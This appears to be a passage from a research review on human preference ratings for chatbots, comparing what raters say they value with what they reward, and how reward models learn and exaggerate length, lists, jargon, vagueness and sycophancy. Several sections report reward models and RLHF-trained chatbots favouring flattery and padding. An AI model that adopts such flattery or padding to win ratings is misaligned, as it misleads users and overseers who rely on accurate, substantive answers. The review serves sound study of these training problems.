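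Movva and colleagues found that their features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model reached 0.766, so the features gave about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. Three outside machine-learning researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features to be helpful and all 47 to be interpretable. A second embedding model and a second training run produced similar features.

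The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that raters had written for their choices in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair of responses being compared, while 33% matched at least one of an equal number of inactive features. Raters were therefore often describing real differences between the responses. The test doesn't show that those differences decided the votes, because a feature can be active without predicting the choice.

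The feature names are approximate. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the significance test, and the average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

The embeddings used in this method probably don't represent whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed most questions with objectively correct answers. Accuracy therefore could not have appeared among the features, however much raters cared about it. Each regression also contains only one feature plus length, so two overlapping features can both appear to explain the same votes.

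### The same feature in different datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. They express each weight as the change in a response's win rate between pairs where it has more of the feature than its rival and pairs where it has less, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means that the response with the feature wins about 35% of the time. (On this scale, the 62.9% for severe errors on Chatbot Arena would be a change of about 26 points.)

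| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
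| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

Chatbot Arena users voted against refusals even when the alternative was unsafe, while HH-RLHF raters preferred the refusal. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train on contradictory signals. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test (random guessing scores 25%).

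The largest weight in the table reflects how Community Alignment's raters marked down responses that brought up sustainability. The examples suggest that they did so because the subject had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

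Differences between datasets don't necessarily reflect differences between people, because raters can only express a preference about things that vary among the responses they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so its responses differed more in content.

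Raters within a dataset differ too. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided raters as much.

The task matters as well. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, present PROFILE, a method that scores one property at a time:

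score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the property, D the number in which it has less, and T the number of ties. If the preferred response is longer in 60 pairs out of 100, shorter in 35 and equally long in 5, length scores 0.25. The score uses no regression and doesn't adjust for other properties, so it is closest to a plain correlation.

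In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, people favoured summaries that matched the intent and formality of the original post. In two other datasets, one of answers on a Reddit forum about academia and one of long answers to general questions, the most important property was whether the response addressed the core question. Length ranked fifth of ten properties for the summaries, fourth of nine for the forum answers and second of ten for the long answers.

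Hallucination, the share of claims that don't match the source, ranked in the bottom three each time. Oh and colleagues appear to rank properties from the most positive score to the most negative, so a fault that raters punished heavily would also be at the bottom. The low rank therefore doesn't show that people didn't care about hallucination.

### Reading and listening

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people judge the same words differently when they hear them than when they read them. They took 100 pairs of responses from PRISM and made a spoken version of each with text-to-speech software. They randomly assigned people to read or listen, and analysed ratings from 94 participants on a scale from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"). Each response had about nine ratings in each format.

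The researchers regressed the scores on length, order of presentation, number of pairs already rated and format, using a mixed-effects model to account for differences in rater leniency and response quality. A one-unit increase in length, apparently one standard deviation, was associated with scores 4.9 points higher among readers and about 3.4 points higher among listeners. The second response in a pair scored 2.6 points higher than the first in both formats.

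Raters were randomly assigned to read or listen, so the difference between the two length weights is an effect of the format. The difference is only just significant, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 3.02. Listeners had to play each response to the end before rating it, which may be why length impressed them less. Length was not randomised, so the weights may also include the value of whatever the longer responses added.

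Readers and listeners favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Noise may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all. The average scores had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the differences between paired responses were as reliable as the scores, and both groups had the same underlying preferences, they would agree on about 78% of pairs. That estimate may be too high, because differences are often less reliable than the scores themselves, especially when many pairs are nearly tied. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only the clearer preferences.

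### Instructions and weights side by side

| Ratings | What raters had to judge | What carried most weight | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' scores (Hosking and colleagues) | How happy they would be with the response | Refusals | Small weight | Longer is better until repetition sets in |
| Chatbot Arena (Li and colleagues) | Which response they preferred | Depends on the request | 62.9% chance of winning with fewer severe errors | In the top three for 4 of 11 types of request |
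| Community Alignment (Movva and colleagues) | Which response they preferred in a conversation about values | Lists rather than paragraphs | Not measured | Held constant |
| Long answers to general questions (Oh and colleagues) | Factual accuracy and usefulness | Dealing with the core question | Low rank, which could mean either neglect or punishment of errors | Second of ten properties |
| PRISM responses, read (Broukhim and colleagues) | Quality, from terrible to perfect | The regression tested only length and presentation | Not measured | +4.9 points |
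| PRISM responses, heard (Broukhim and colleagues) | Quality, from terrible to perfect | The regression tested only length and presentation | Not measured | +3.4 points |

Only the raters of long answers had explicit instructions to judge accuracy, and their result is the hardest to interpret. The other raters could use any criteria they liked, so a small weight on accuracy doesn't mean they ignored instructions. Measuring how much instructions change the weights would require giving two groups of raters the same responses and telling only one group to put accuracy first.

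### Why results on length conflict

Most of these analyses link longer responses to better ratings, but HUMAINE found that more verbose responses were slightly less likely to win. The results could differ in this way even if raters in all the studies had the same taste in length.

One reason is that the relationship isn't a straight line. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Suppose that everyone's scores follow this curve:

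score = 70 − (words − 300)² / 5,000

A 100-word response scores 62, 200-word and 400-word responses both score 68, and a 500-word response scores 62. A dataset that compares 100-word responses with 200-word ones would show that people prefer longer responses, one that compares 200 words with 400 would show no preference, and one that compares 400 with 500 would show that people prefer shorter responses. The responses that Li and colleagues analysed averaged 165 words. If more recent chatbots write much longer responses, extra words could easily have stopped helping.

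The meaning of the weight on length also depends on which other properties the analysis includes. Oh and colleagues score length by itself, so their weight also reflects any useful facts that longer responses contain. Li and colleagues include a separate property for rich information, so their weight is closer to the effect of using more words to convey the same content. If raters reward detail but dislike padding, the first kind of weight would be positive and the second negative.

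Researchers also define length differently. Li and colleagues treat two responses as equally long if the shorter has at least 70% as many words as the longer, so responses of 100 and 140 words count as a tie. Broukhim and colleagues count characters, and drew a quarter of their pairs from the 10% of conversations with the largest differences in length. HUMAINE measured verbosity, a term that suggests more words than the answer needs.

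The sign of a single weight on length depends on the mix of requests in the dataset. In Chatbot Arena, votes for thorough answers appear to outnumber votes for concise ones, based on the reasons that Vodrahalli and colleagues extracted from the data, though those may not be the voters' own reasons.

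## Comparing one person's stated and revealed criteria

Most of those studies recorded how people rated responses, but not what the same people said they valued. PRISM recorded both, so most of the evidence on how the two relate in individual raters comes from it.

### How PRISM recorded both

Kirk and colleagues collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Each participant went through five steps:

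1. She filled in a survey, which included the sliders for how important various attributes of AI responses were to her.
2. She opened about six conversations, two on any subject, two on something connected with her values and two on something controversial.
3. In each one, she scored up to four models' responses to her opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it.
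4. She carried on talking to the model she had scored highest and scored two of its responses at each turn.
5. At the end, she rated how well her favourite opening response had done on each attribute and how important each attribute had been in choosing it. She also commented on the whole conversation in her own words.

Because of this order, the responses couldn't influence the importance ratings, whereas the reasons concerned a response she had already picked.

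Those reasons correlated strongly with the performance scores for the same attributes, except for safety. They correlated weakly with the importance ratings, but that doesn't show whether people reward what they say they value, because the reasons and the importance ratings are both self-reports and the comparison doesn't use the 1–100 scores.

The weak correlation could come from the conversations themselves. For example, a person who cares about factual accuracy might have spent one of them asking for dinner ideas. It could also come from the design of the task, because participants scored most of the reasons near the top of the slider, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Kirk and colleagues suggest the conversations, the task design and the models as possible causes, but don't test them.

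### The weight on length

Chen and colleagues regressed the scores of 29,347 opening responses, from 7,978 conversations with 1,396 participants, on twelve features of the text. They included a fixed effect for each conversation, so they compared only responses to the same prompt, scored by the same person. They also controlled for which model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen.

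Seven of the features were text proxies, one for each attribute in the analysis. The other five, which were not in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases such as "great question", and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers.

Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation went with a score 5.56 points higher. Similarity to the prompt, the proxy for helpfulness, came next at 3.69 points. Refusal language lowered scores by 2.14 points, and lists and headings raised them by 1.93. Phrases urging caution, the proxy for safety, made almost no difference (0.05).

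Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length from affecting the ratings by telling the models to use 50 words or fewer. The median response still had 57 words, and 12.9% of responses broke off mid-sentence when they reached a technical limit. The weight of 5.56 points therefore comes from very short responses and may not hold for longer ones.

The model that wrote a response and its position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variance in scores within conversations. Adding the text proxies for the surveyed criteria raised this to 22.6%, adding the five unsurveyed features (which cover length, layout and refusals) instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both raised it to 25.6%. Averaged over the two orders in which the sets can be added, the unsurveyed features contribute 3.3 percentage points and the proxies 2.8. The unsurveyed features therefore predict scores at least as well as the proxies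 do. But most of the proxies are poor, so this doesn't mean that length matters to people as much as accuracy and helpfulness do.

Better models might also write longer responses. Controlling for the model addresses most of this problem, and the later turns provide another check because the same model wrote both responses in those turns. The weight on length fell to 1.84 points but was still clearly positive.

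### Testing whether people reward what they value

These weights are averages over everyone. To bring in stated priorities, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each proxy depend on how important the participant had said the attribute was:

score = constant for the conversation + (β + γ × S) × x + other terms

Here x is how much of the feature a response has. S is the importance that the participant gave the matching attribute, measured in standard deviations above or below her own average for the seven attributes. β is the feature's weight for a participant who gave the attribute her average rating, and γ is how much the weight rises with each standard deviation of importance. Statisticians call γ × S × x an interaction term.

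For helpfulness, β is 3.69 and γ is 0.69. Someone who rated helpfulness one standard deviation above her average would have a weight of about 4.4 points on similarity to the prompt, compared with 3.0 for someone who rated it one below. If γ were zero, knowing how much a person says she values helpfulness would not help predict how much she rewards it.

The test compares people with one another, so a positive γ means that people who say they prioritise an attribute reward it more than people who don't. All of them could still reward length more than any attribute they named.

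| Attribute | Text proxy | Association with participants' perception of the attribute | Interaction with stated importance (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's description of herself | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Creative | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Well written | No broken-off or repeated text | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Factual | Numbers and names | 0.01 | −0.30 |
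| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Safe | Phrases urging caution | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Helpful | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The seven interactions averaged 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the priorities among participants 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. The real pairing of people with their priorities didn't do reliably better than the random ones (p = 0.17). Only helpfulness showed any sign of a link, which survived a correction for multiple tests with absolute importance ratings but not with relative ones.

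### Using other people's perceptions

Most of the proxies barely match what participants perceived (third column of the table), which may explain this result. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute in two other ways.

One measure combined all twelve features, weighting each by how well it predicts participants' perception of the attribute. For factuality, for example, length can get more weight than numbers and names.

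The other measure ignored the text of the response and relied on how other participants had perceived responses from the same model. If they had found those responses factual, every response from that model got a high factuality score. The researchers call this an aggregate attribute profile. They calculated the composites and profiles on a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so no participant's own perceptions entered the measure used for her scores.

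| Measure of the attribute | Average interaction, each measure separately | Average interaction, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Composite of twelve features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Profile of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who prioritised an attribute gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. The gap between profiles and proxies was positive in all 50 random splits. The composites fell in between, but their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish them from either the profiles or the proxies.

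Good models tend to be good at everything, so a profile for factuality might measure general quality. To check, Chen and colleagues mismatched the pairs, for example by pairing one attribute's importance with another's profile. Over six rearrangements, the average interaction was −0.06 and the largest was 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs. They also subtracted each model's general quality, measured as its average over the seven attributes, and an interaction of 0.29 remained.

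The fall from 0.93 to 0.29 may be mostly a change of units, rather than a sign that general quality explained two-thirds of the result. The profiles for different attributes correlate at 0.92 on average, so without general quality they vary only about a quarter as much. If the researchers rescaled what was left to a standard deviation of one, as they did with the text features, an unchanged effect would appear as about 0.24. General quality also largely cancels out when priorities are relative, because someone who puts one attribute above her average has to put others below it.

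The smaller figure better reflects the practical effect, since hardly any model is a full standard deviation better on one attribute and no better on the rest. By that figure, someone who rates an attribute's importance one standard deviation above her average gives about 0.3 points more to a model that stands out on it. By comparison, her highest and lowest scores in a typical conversation are 52 points apart.

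The interaction was weakest for reflecting the participant's values (0.17 with all three measures together) and for creativity (0.31), and neither was distinguishable from zero. It was strongest for helpfulness (1.50). Other people's opinions are probably a poor guide to whether a response reflects a participant's own values, so the weak result for values doesn't mean that participants who wanted such responses failed to reward them.

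### What requests and reasons add

Participants who asked for shorter responses more often than longer ones tended to give length less weight when scoring. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter responses and subtracted the share in which she asked for longer ones. The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each unit of this difference. A participant who asked for shorter responses in one of five other conversations would have a weight about 1.2 points below average. One who asked every time would have a weight near zero, though almost nobody did.

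The relationship held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations (−3.50), so it doesn't depend on people describing scores they had already given. It also held when they added the seven stated priorities to the regression. Relative priorities did not detectably help predict the weight on length.

Requests made in the same conversation had no clear relationship with the weight on length (−0.39, with a confidence interval from about −1.6 to 0.8). This is compatible with the result for requests made in other conversations, once the difference in units is taken into account. One request in the same conversation changes the measure by a whole unit, whereas one request in five other conversations changes it by 0.2. The comparison is therefore between −0.39 and −1.2, and −1.2 is within the confidence interval.

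The text-matching rules are a weaker point. They detected at least one request for a shorter response from about 100 participants, but only 22 such requests were in the 7,518 conversations the researchers set aside to check the rules. Most of the others seem to come from the texts used to develop the rules. An independent coder agreed with 77% of the 22. Detection errors could make the relationship look weaker or stronger than it is.

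In contrast, participants' reasons were only weakly related to measurable features of the text. The importance they gave an attribute as a reason had a standardised association of 0.031 with the matching text proxy and 0.045 with length, compared with 0.55 with their own perception of the attribute. Someone who said she chose a response because it was creative usually also rated it as creative, and her perceptions of other attributes were much less closely related to that reason.

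This supports the idea that people can describe an impression without identifying what produced it. However, participants rated the nearly identical statements "this response was creative" and "I chose this response because it was creative" in the same sitting. Some of the association would exist even if they had made up their reasons on the spot, as long as they were consistent.

### Predicting one person's choices

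If stated priorities carry useful information about a person, they should help to predict which responses she will prefer. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to other people's scores and used it to put the responses in each held-out conversation in order. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly without knowing anything about the individual. They then added different kinds of information:

| What the researchers added or changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
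|---|---|---|
| Requests about length and comments on formatting and refusals | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Stated priorities combined with model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Stated priorities combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
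| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one extra correct pair in 770, and a gain of 1.11 points is about one in 90. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, so even the small gain from comments may be due to chance.

People differed in what they rewarded. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averaged 0.23 and varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17 (both in units of each person's own spread of scores). If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal. But the weight varied just as much between conversations by the same person, and the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's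 weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only 0.02. Simulations with this little data gave roughly the same correlation, even when the differences between people were real.

### Readers of fiction

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) has more judgements per person, which should help with this comparison. Its 60 readers first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued in a text, such as rich characters or a gripping plot. Each reader then chose between the texts in 100 pairs, mostly extracts of about 150 words from novels, stories and poems. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

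A separate model for each reader, trained on 90 of their choices, predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers was 62.4% accurate on new choices by readers in its training data and 63.4% accurate on choices by readers outside it. Chung and colleagues suggest that the difference may exist because the survey missed what mattered, because 60 people are too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or because the answers contradict the choices.

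The difference may also be partly an artefact. Chung and colleagues tested each personal model after each of its ten rounds of training and kept the best test accuracy. If they did this separately for each set of ten held-out choices, the procedure would produce high scores even without any learning. The best of ten independent attempts to guess ten coin flips averages 74% correct. Successive rounds of training produce similar models, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler personal model, a logistic regression without this problem, was 62.4% accurate, the same as the best model that used survey answers.

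That doesn't make the survey as informative as 90 choices, because the survey-based model also learned what readers in general liked. For example, nearly all of them tended to prefer text written by a language model to text written by people. Chung and colleagues don't report how well a pooled model would predict individual choices without the survey. Chen and colleagues had such a baseline for PRISM, so they could see how little stated priorities added.

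### PRISM participants two years later

Predicting which existing response a person will choose is different from writing responses that person will like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the latter by inviting PRISM participants back in 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. In each of four conversations, a participant wrote a prompt, saw responses from four unlabelled models and picked a favourite.

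The four models were variants of Llama, an open model from Meta. The first was the standard version, and the researchers trained the second on all participants' PRISM ratings together. They trained the third on the same ratings but gave it a short list of learned numbers representing each participant's tastes. The fourth received a written description of the participant, which contained either her demographics alone or her demographics and a summary of her stated preferences and past conversations.

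| Model | Share of first choices | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with personal tastes | 31.8% | 355 (both trained models together) |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | 355 (both trained models together) |
| Standard | 22.0% | 306 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | 262 |

Personal training was only slightly better than pooled training. The difference was borderline statistically significant in participants' first choices and not significant in the rankings they gave after longer conversations.

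Length again predicted what people chose. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the trained models' extra 49 characters would raise their odds of being preferred to the standard model by about 25%. The actual increases were 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personal one, so length could account for most of the gain from pooled training but only about half of the gain from personal training.

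The poor result for written descriptions isn't strong evidence against using stated preferences. Participants rated the personally trained model 65 out of 100 on average, about six points above the standard model. Models given the fuller description averaged 59, about the same as the standard model, and those given only demographics averaged 52. The descriptions of people's preferences seem to have made little difference, while demographics made the responses worse, just as they made the predictions for PRISM worse. The models were also fairly small and had simple instructions, and Kirk and colleagues expect the approach to work better with leading models.

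Participants' stated preferences appeared stable. When the researchers showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. Given the chance to edit it, 47% did so, mostly with small changes. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words on a screen, and many people in Wu's choice blindness experiment did not object when they were shown the wrong choice as their own. Asking for a new description before showing the old one would have been a better test.

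Their judgements were less stable, even within a single trial. The model a participant rated highest was also the one she ranked first in 68.8% of cases. Given her profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o identified the model she ranked first 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of its errors therefore reflect inconsistency that no profile could predict.

Participants also rewarded traits they had not been asked about. An automated scorer scored the models' replies for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and each additional point was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher, after controlling for length and other traits. The trained models scored about half a point higher on sycophancy than the others. The specificity of the replies had a larger weight, 4.88 points, so participants were not mainly rewarding flattery.

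### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between stated priorities and scores. More than one could be true.

People may lack insight into what they reward, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the link between stated and revealed criteria did appear when the researchers measured the attributes better, using other people's perceptions. Participants who asked for shorter responses also rewarded length less, so some of them evidently knew what they wanted. Most participants made no detectable request about length, and the survey didn't let them say whether it mattered to them, so they can't have been wrong about it. Testing one person's self-insight also requires a reliable estimate of that person's weights, and PRISM is too small to provide one.

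Of the possible explanations, Chen and colleagues favour mismatched measures most, though cautiously. Mismatch is certainly part of the answer, because most of the proxies are poor. But the link should then be stronger for the better proxies, and it isn't. Only the proxies for good writing and for several viewpoints were clearly related to what participants perceived, and their interactions were 0.13 and 0.10. The largest interaction was for helpfulness, which had one of the poor proxies. These estimates are imprecise, and even the better proxies were weak, so the pattern doesn't refute the explanation, but it does mean that the support comes almost entirely from the model profiles.

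The profiles also differ from the proxies because they average the opinions of many people. A profile therefore contains less noise than a measure of one response, and noise in a measure pulls its interaction towards zero. The profiles for most attributes were similar in two random halves of the raters, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.83, while the composites correlated at only 0.01 to 0.12 with the perceptions they were supposed to predict. Profiles may therefore have done better because they were more reliable, rather than because people think in terms of perceived attributes. They also rest only on responses that somebody had chosen as the best of the four. General quality is a less likely explanation, given the mismatched pairs.

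Finally, what people reward depends on the request. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. People penalized refusal language less on controversial subjects, perhaps because a refusal to take sides seemed more reasonable there. A single importance rating can't reflect these changes. But accounting for context hardly reduced the stable differences between people, so context can't be the only reason their stated and revealed criteria differ.

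Chen and colleagues wrote a plan before examining the results, though they didn't register it publicly. Their main planned analysis was the test with text proxies, in which they found nothing, and the profiles were planned only as a secondary check. They added the comparison of the three measures, the analysis of requests and the full set of predictions later. They describe these additions as exploratory, so the findings would need to be confirmed on another dataset.

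### An experiment to separate the explanations

In PRISM, participants chose their own prompts, and nobody controlled what the models wrote or checked whether it was true. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that controls these factors. Participants would first state their priorities, both in general terms and for concrete properties of the same kind. They would then judge responses whose attributes independent assessors had established and whose concrete properties the researchers had varied.

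For accuracy and length, the researchers could write four versions of each response: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. Beforehand, they would ask each participant how much she cares about accuracy and about brevity, and also how many words she would like and how much a factual error should cost. Each explanation then predicts something different:

- If measures were the problem, people who say they care about accuracy should penalise errors more than others do, even though a count of names and numbers would still show no link. They would have to know about the errors, which the researchers could point out to half of them.
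- If the profiles did well only because they were averages, the average opinion of many raters should show a link with priorities, while a single rater's opinion should not. The link should grow steadily with the number of opinions in the average.
- If context is responsible, priorities that a participant states for medical questions should match her scores on medical questions better than her general priorities do.
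- If people lack self-insight, those who score repeated responses consistently should still have weights that contradict what they said, in general and in concrete terms.

The last of these is the most demanding, because it requires an accurate set of weights for each person. Participants would have to score many more responses than they did in PRISM, and score some of them twice.

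## What a reward model learns from such ratings

Developers train reward models on what raters choose, not on what raters say matters. If the two differ, a chatbot could pick up habits that nobody asked for. The argument that this harms training has four premises:

1. Ratings reward features that raters don't list among their criteria, such as length.
2. Reward models learn to reward those features too.
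3. Optimisation, which means training a chatbot to get high scores, enlarges the features' effect on its responses.
4. The stated criteria are the ones that should count.

The last premise is debatable. If raters' choices are a better guide to what they want than their statements, a chatbot that learns to write longer answers is giving people what they like.

### Features that nobody mentioned

There is good evidence that raters favor longer responses, but less evidence that they would reject length as a criterion. PRISM's survey, for example, had no question about length. People might also defend the preference for sycophancy found in HUMAINE, or for assertiveness in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, if asked about warmth or confidence.

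An AI judge can be given explicit criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Gemma, an open language model from Google, to choose between responses under the guidance of the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, and then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices. The reward model put a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from a rater whose choices match her stated criteria. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons a rater might prefer a response that endorses a user's false belief. She may find it more supportive, or she may hold the same belief. In the second case she picks the response she thinks is accurate, as she says she does, but the reward model still learns to endorse a falsehood. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that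 this happens most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as in PRISM, HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena, but they haven't tested it.

### Reward models that exaggerate

In theory, a reward model reproduces its raters' preferences. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry loss makes the difference between two responses' scores equal the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Whether the reward model favours agreement with a user's false belief then depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer a response that agrees to one that corrects the user.

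A reward model can score corrections higher than agreement on average even if agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so they average −0.09, and the model would score corrections slightly higher on average.

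Real reward models don't copy this faithfully. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of 80,000 preference pairs.

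The reward models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases. Their rate of disagreement with the human majority, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call the miscalibration rate, was 39.4%. Some disagreement is normal, since OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. The differences in preference rates are therefore better evidence than the miscalibration rate that the models overrate certain features.

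The table compares those rates with those in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. The training column covers only pairs in which the two responses differed on the feature.

| Feature | Training pairs won by the response with the feature | People preferring the exaggerated version | Reward models preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 46% | 34% | 60% |
| Structure | 66% | About the same as the models | 90% |
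| Jargon | 54% | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | 4% | Far fewer than the models | 61% |
| Sycophancy | 47% | About 50% | Slightly fewer than people |

People chose lists as often as the reward models did, and chose flattery slightly more often. But they usually rejected padding and jargon, which the reward models chose much more often. Length had a correlation of 0.67 with one strong reward model's preferences and −0.09 with people's. The average correlation across all five features was 0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. Human judgements are noisier, which pulls their correlations towards zero, but noise alone wouldn't make them negative.

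This affects the first premise as well as the second. In most other datasets, raters scored longer responses higher, but in this one they disliked length when the extra words added nothing. This suggests that raters usually favor longer responses at least partly because those responses tend to contain more useful content.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to imbalances in the training data, which reward models then magnify. That fits structure and jargon, because raters chose responses with those features more often than not, but it doesn't fit length or vagueness, because they chose the longer response slightly less than half the time and the vague one almost never. Length may have helped when other properties were equal, just as a regression weight can be positive when the plain correlation is negative. Or the reward models may have learned the preference from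 something other than raters' choices.

Reward models also have preferences that are hard to trace to any rater's criteria. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that they are sensitive to the writing styles of particular families of language models, so they may reward familiar phrasing rather than quality. According to the paper, this probably affects any reward model trained on common public preference data, because text from those families dominates that data.

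To correct the exaggeration, Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and added the rewritten version to the training data as another losing response. After further training on these examples, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

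The correction reduced miscalibration by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but by only 3.4 points for length. It increased miscalibration for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the added examples, the response with the feature is always the rejected one, so training on them lowers the feature's score whether or not people like it. People did like lists, so lowering their score moved the models away from human judgement. A developer therefore has to know how much people like a feature before deciding to correct for it.

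### What wrong labels do

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu used the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and two language models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Before training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the pairs.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between reward and length |
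|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The ordinary correlation with length rises from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels are swapped, a large increase for a loss of 4.5 points of accuracy. Wu's main text reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. It also comes from the models trained with 50% of labels swapped, whose accuracy was no better than chance.

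Accuracy holds up because random swaps rarely change which response wins more often. If raters prefer a response 80% of the time and 30% of labels are swapped, it still wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of the time in the training data. A reward model trained on enough such data would still rank it first, but with a smaller lead. Wu found that the average lead of chosen responses over rejected ones halved at a swap rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

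At 50%, the labels are random and contain no information about raters, so the rank correlation of 0.39 must come from the model or the training procedure. The scores there are so close together that their order hardly matters, but the same tendency may have more influence when labels are only partly random. A reward model trained on inconsistent ratings could then favour length more than the raters do.

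Raters are most inconsistent on close calls, so Wu also swapped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. That nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Swapping every label on the close calls is harsher than real inconsistency, since a rater who guesses on them gets only about half wrong.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, a simple form of optimisation in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on unswapped labels. Selecting with a reward model trained on unswapped labels raised these scores by 0.335, while selecting with one trained with 50% of labels swapped gave essentially no improvement.

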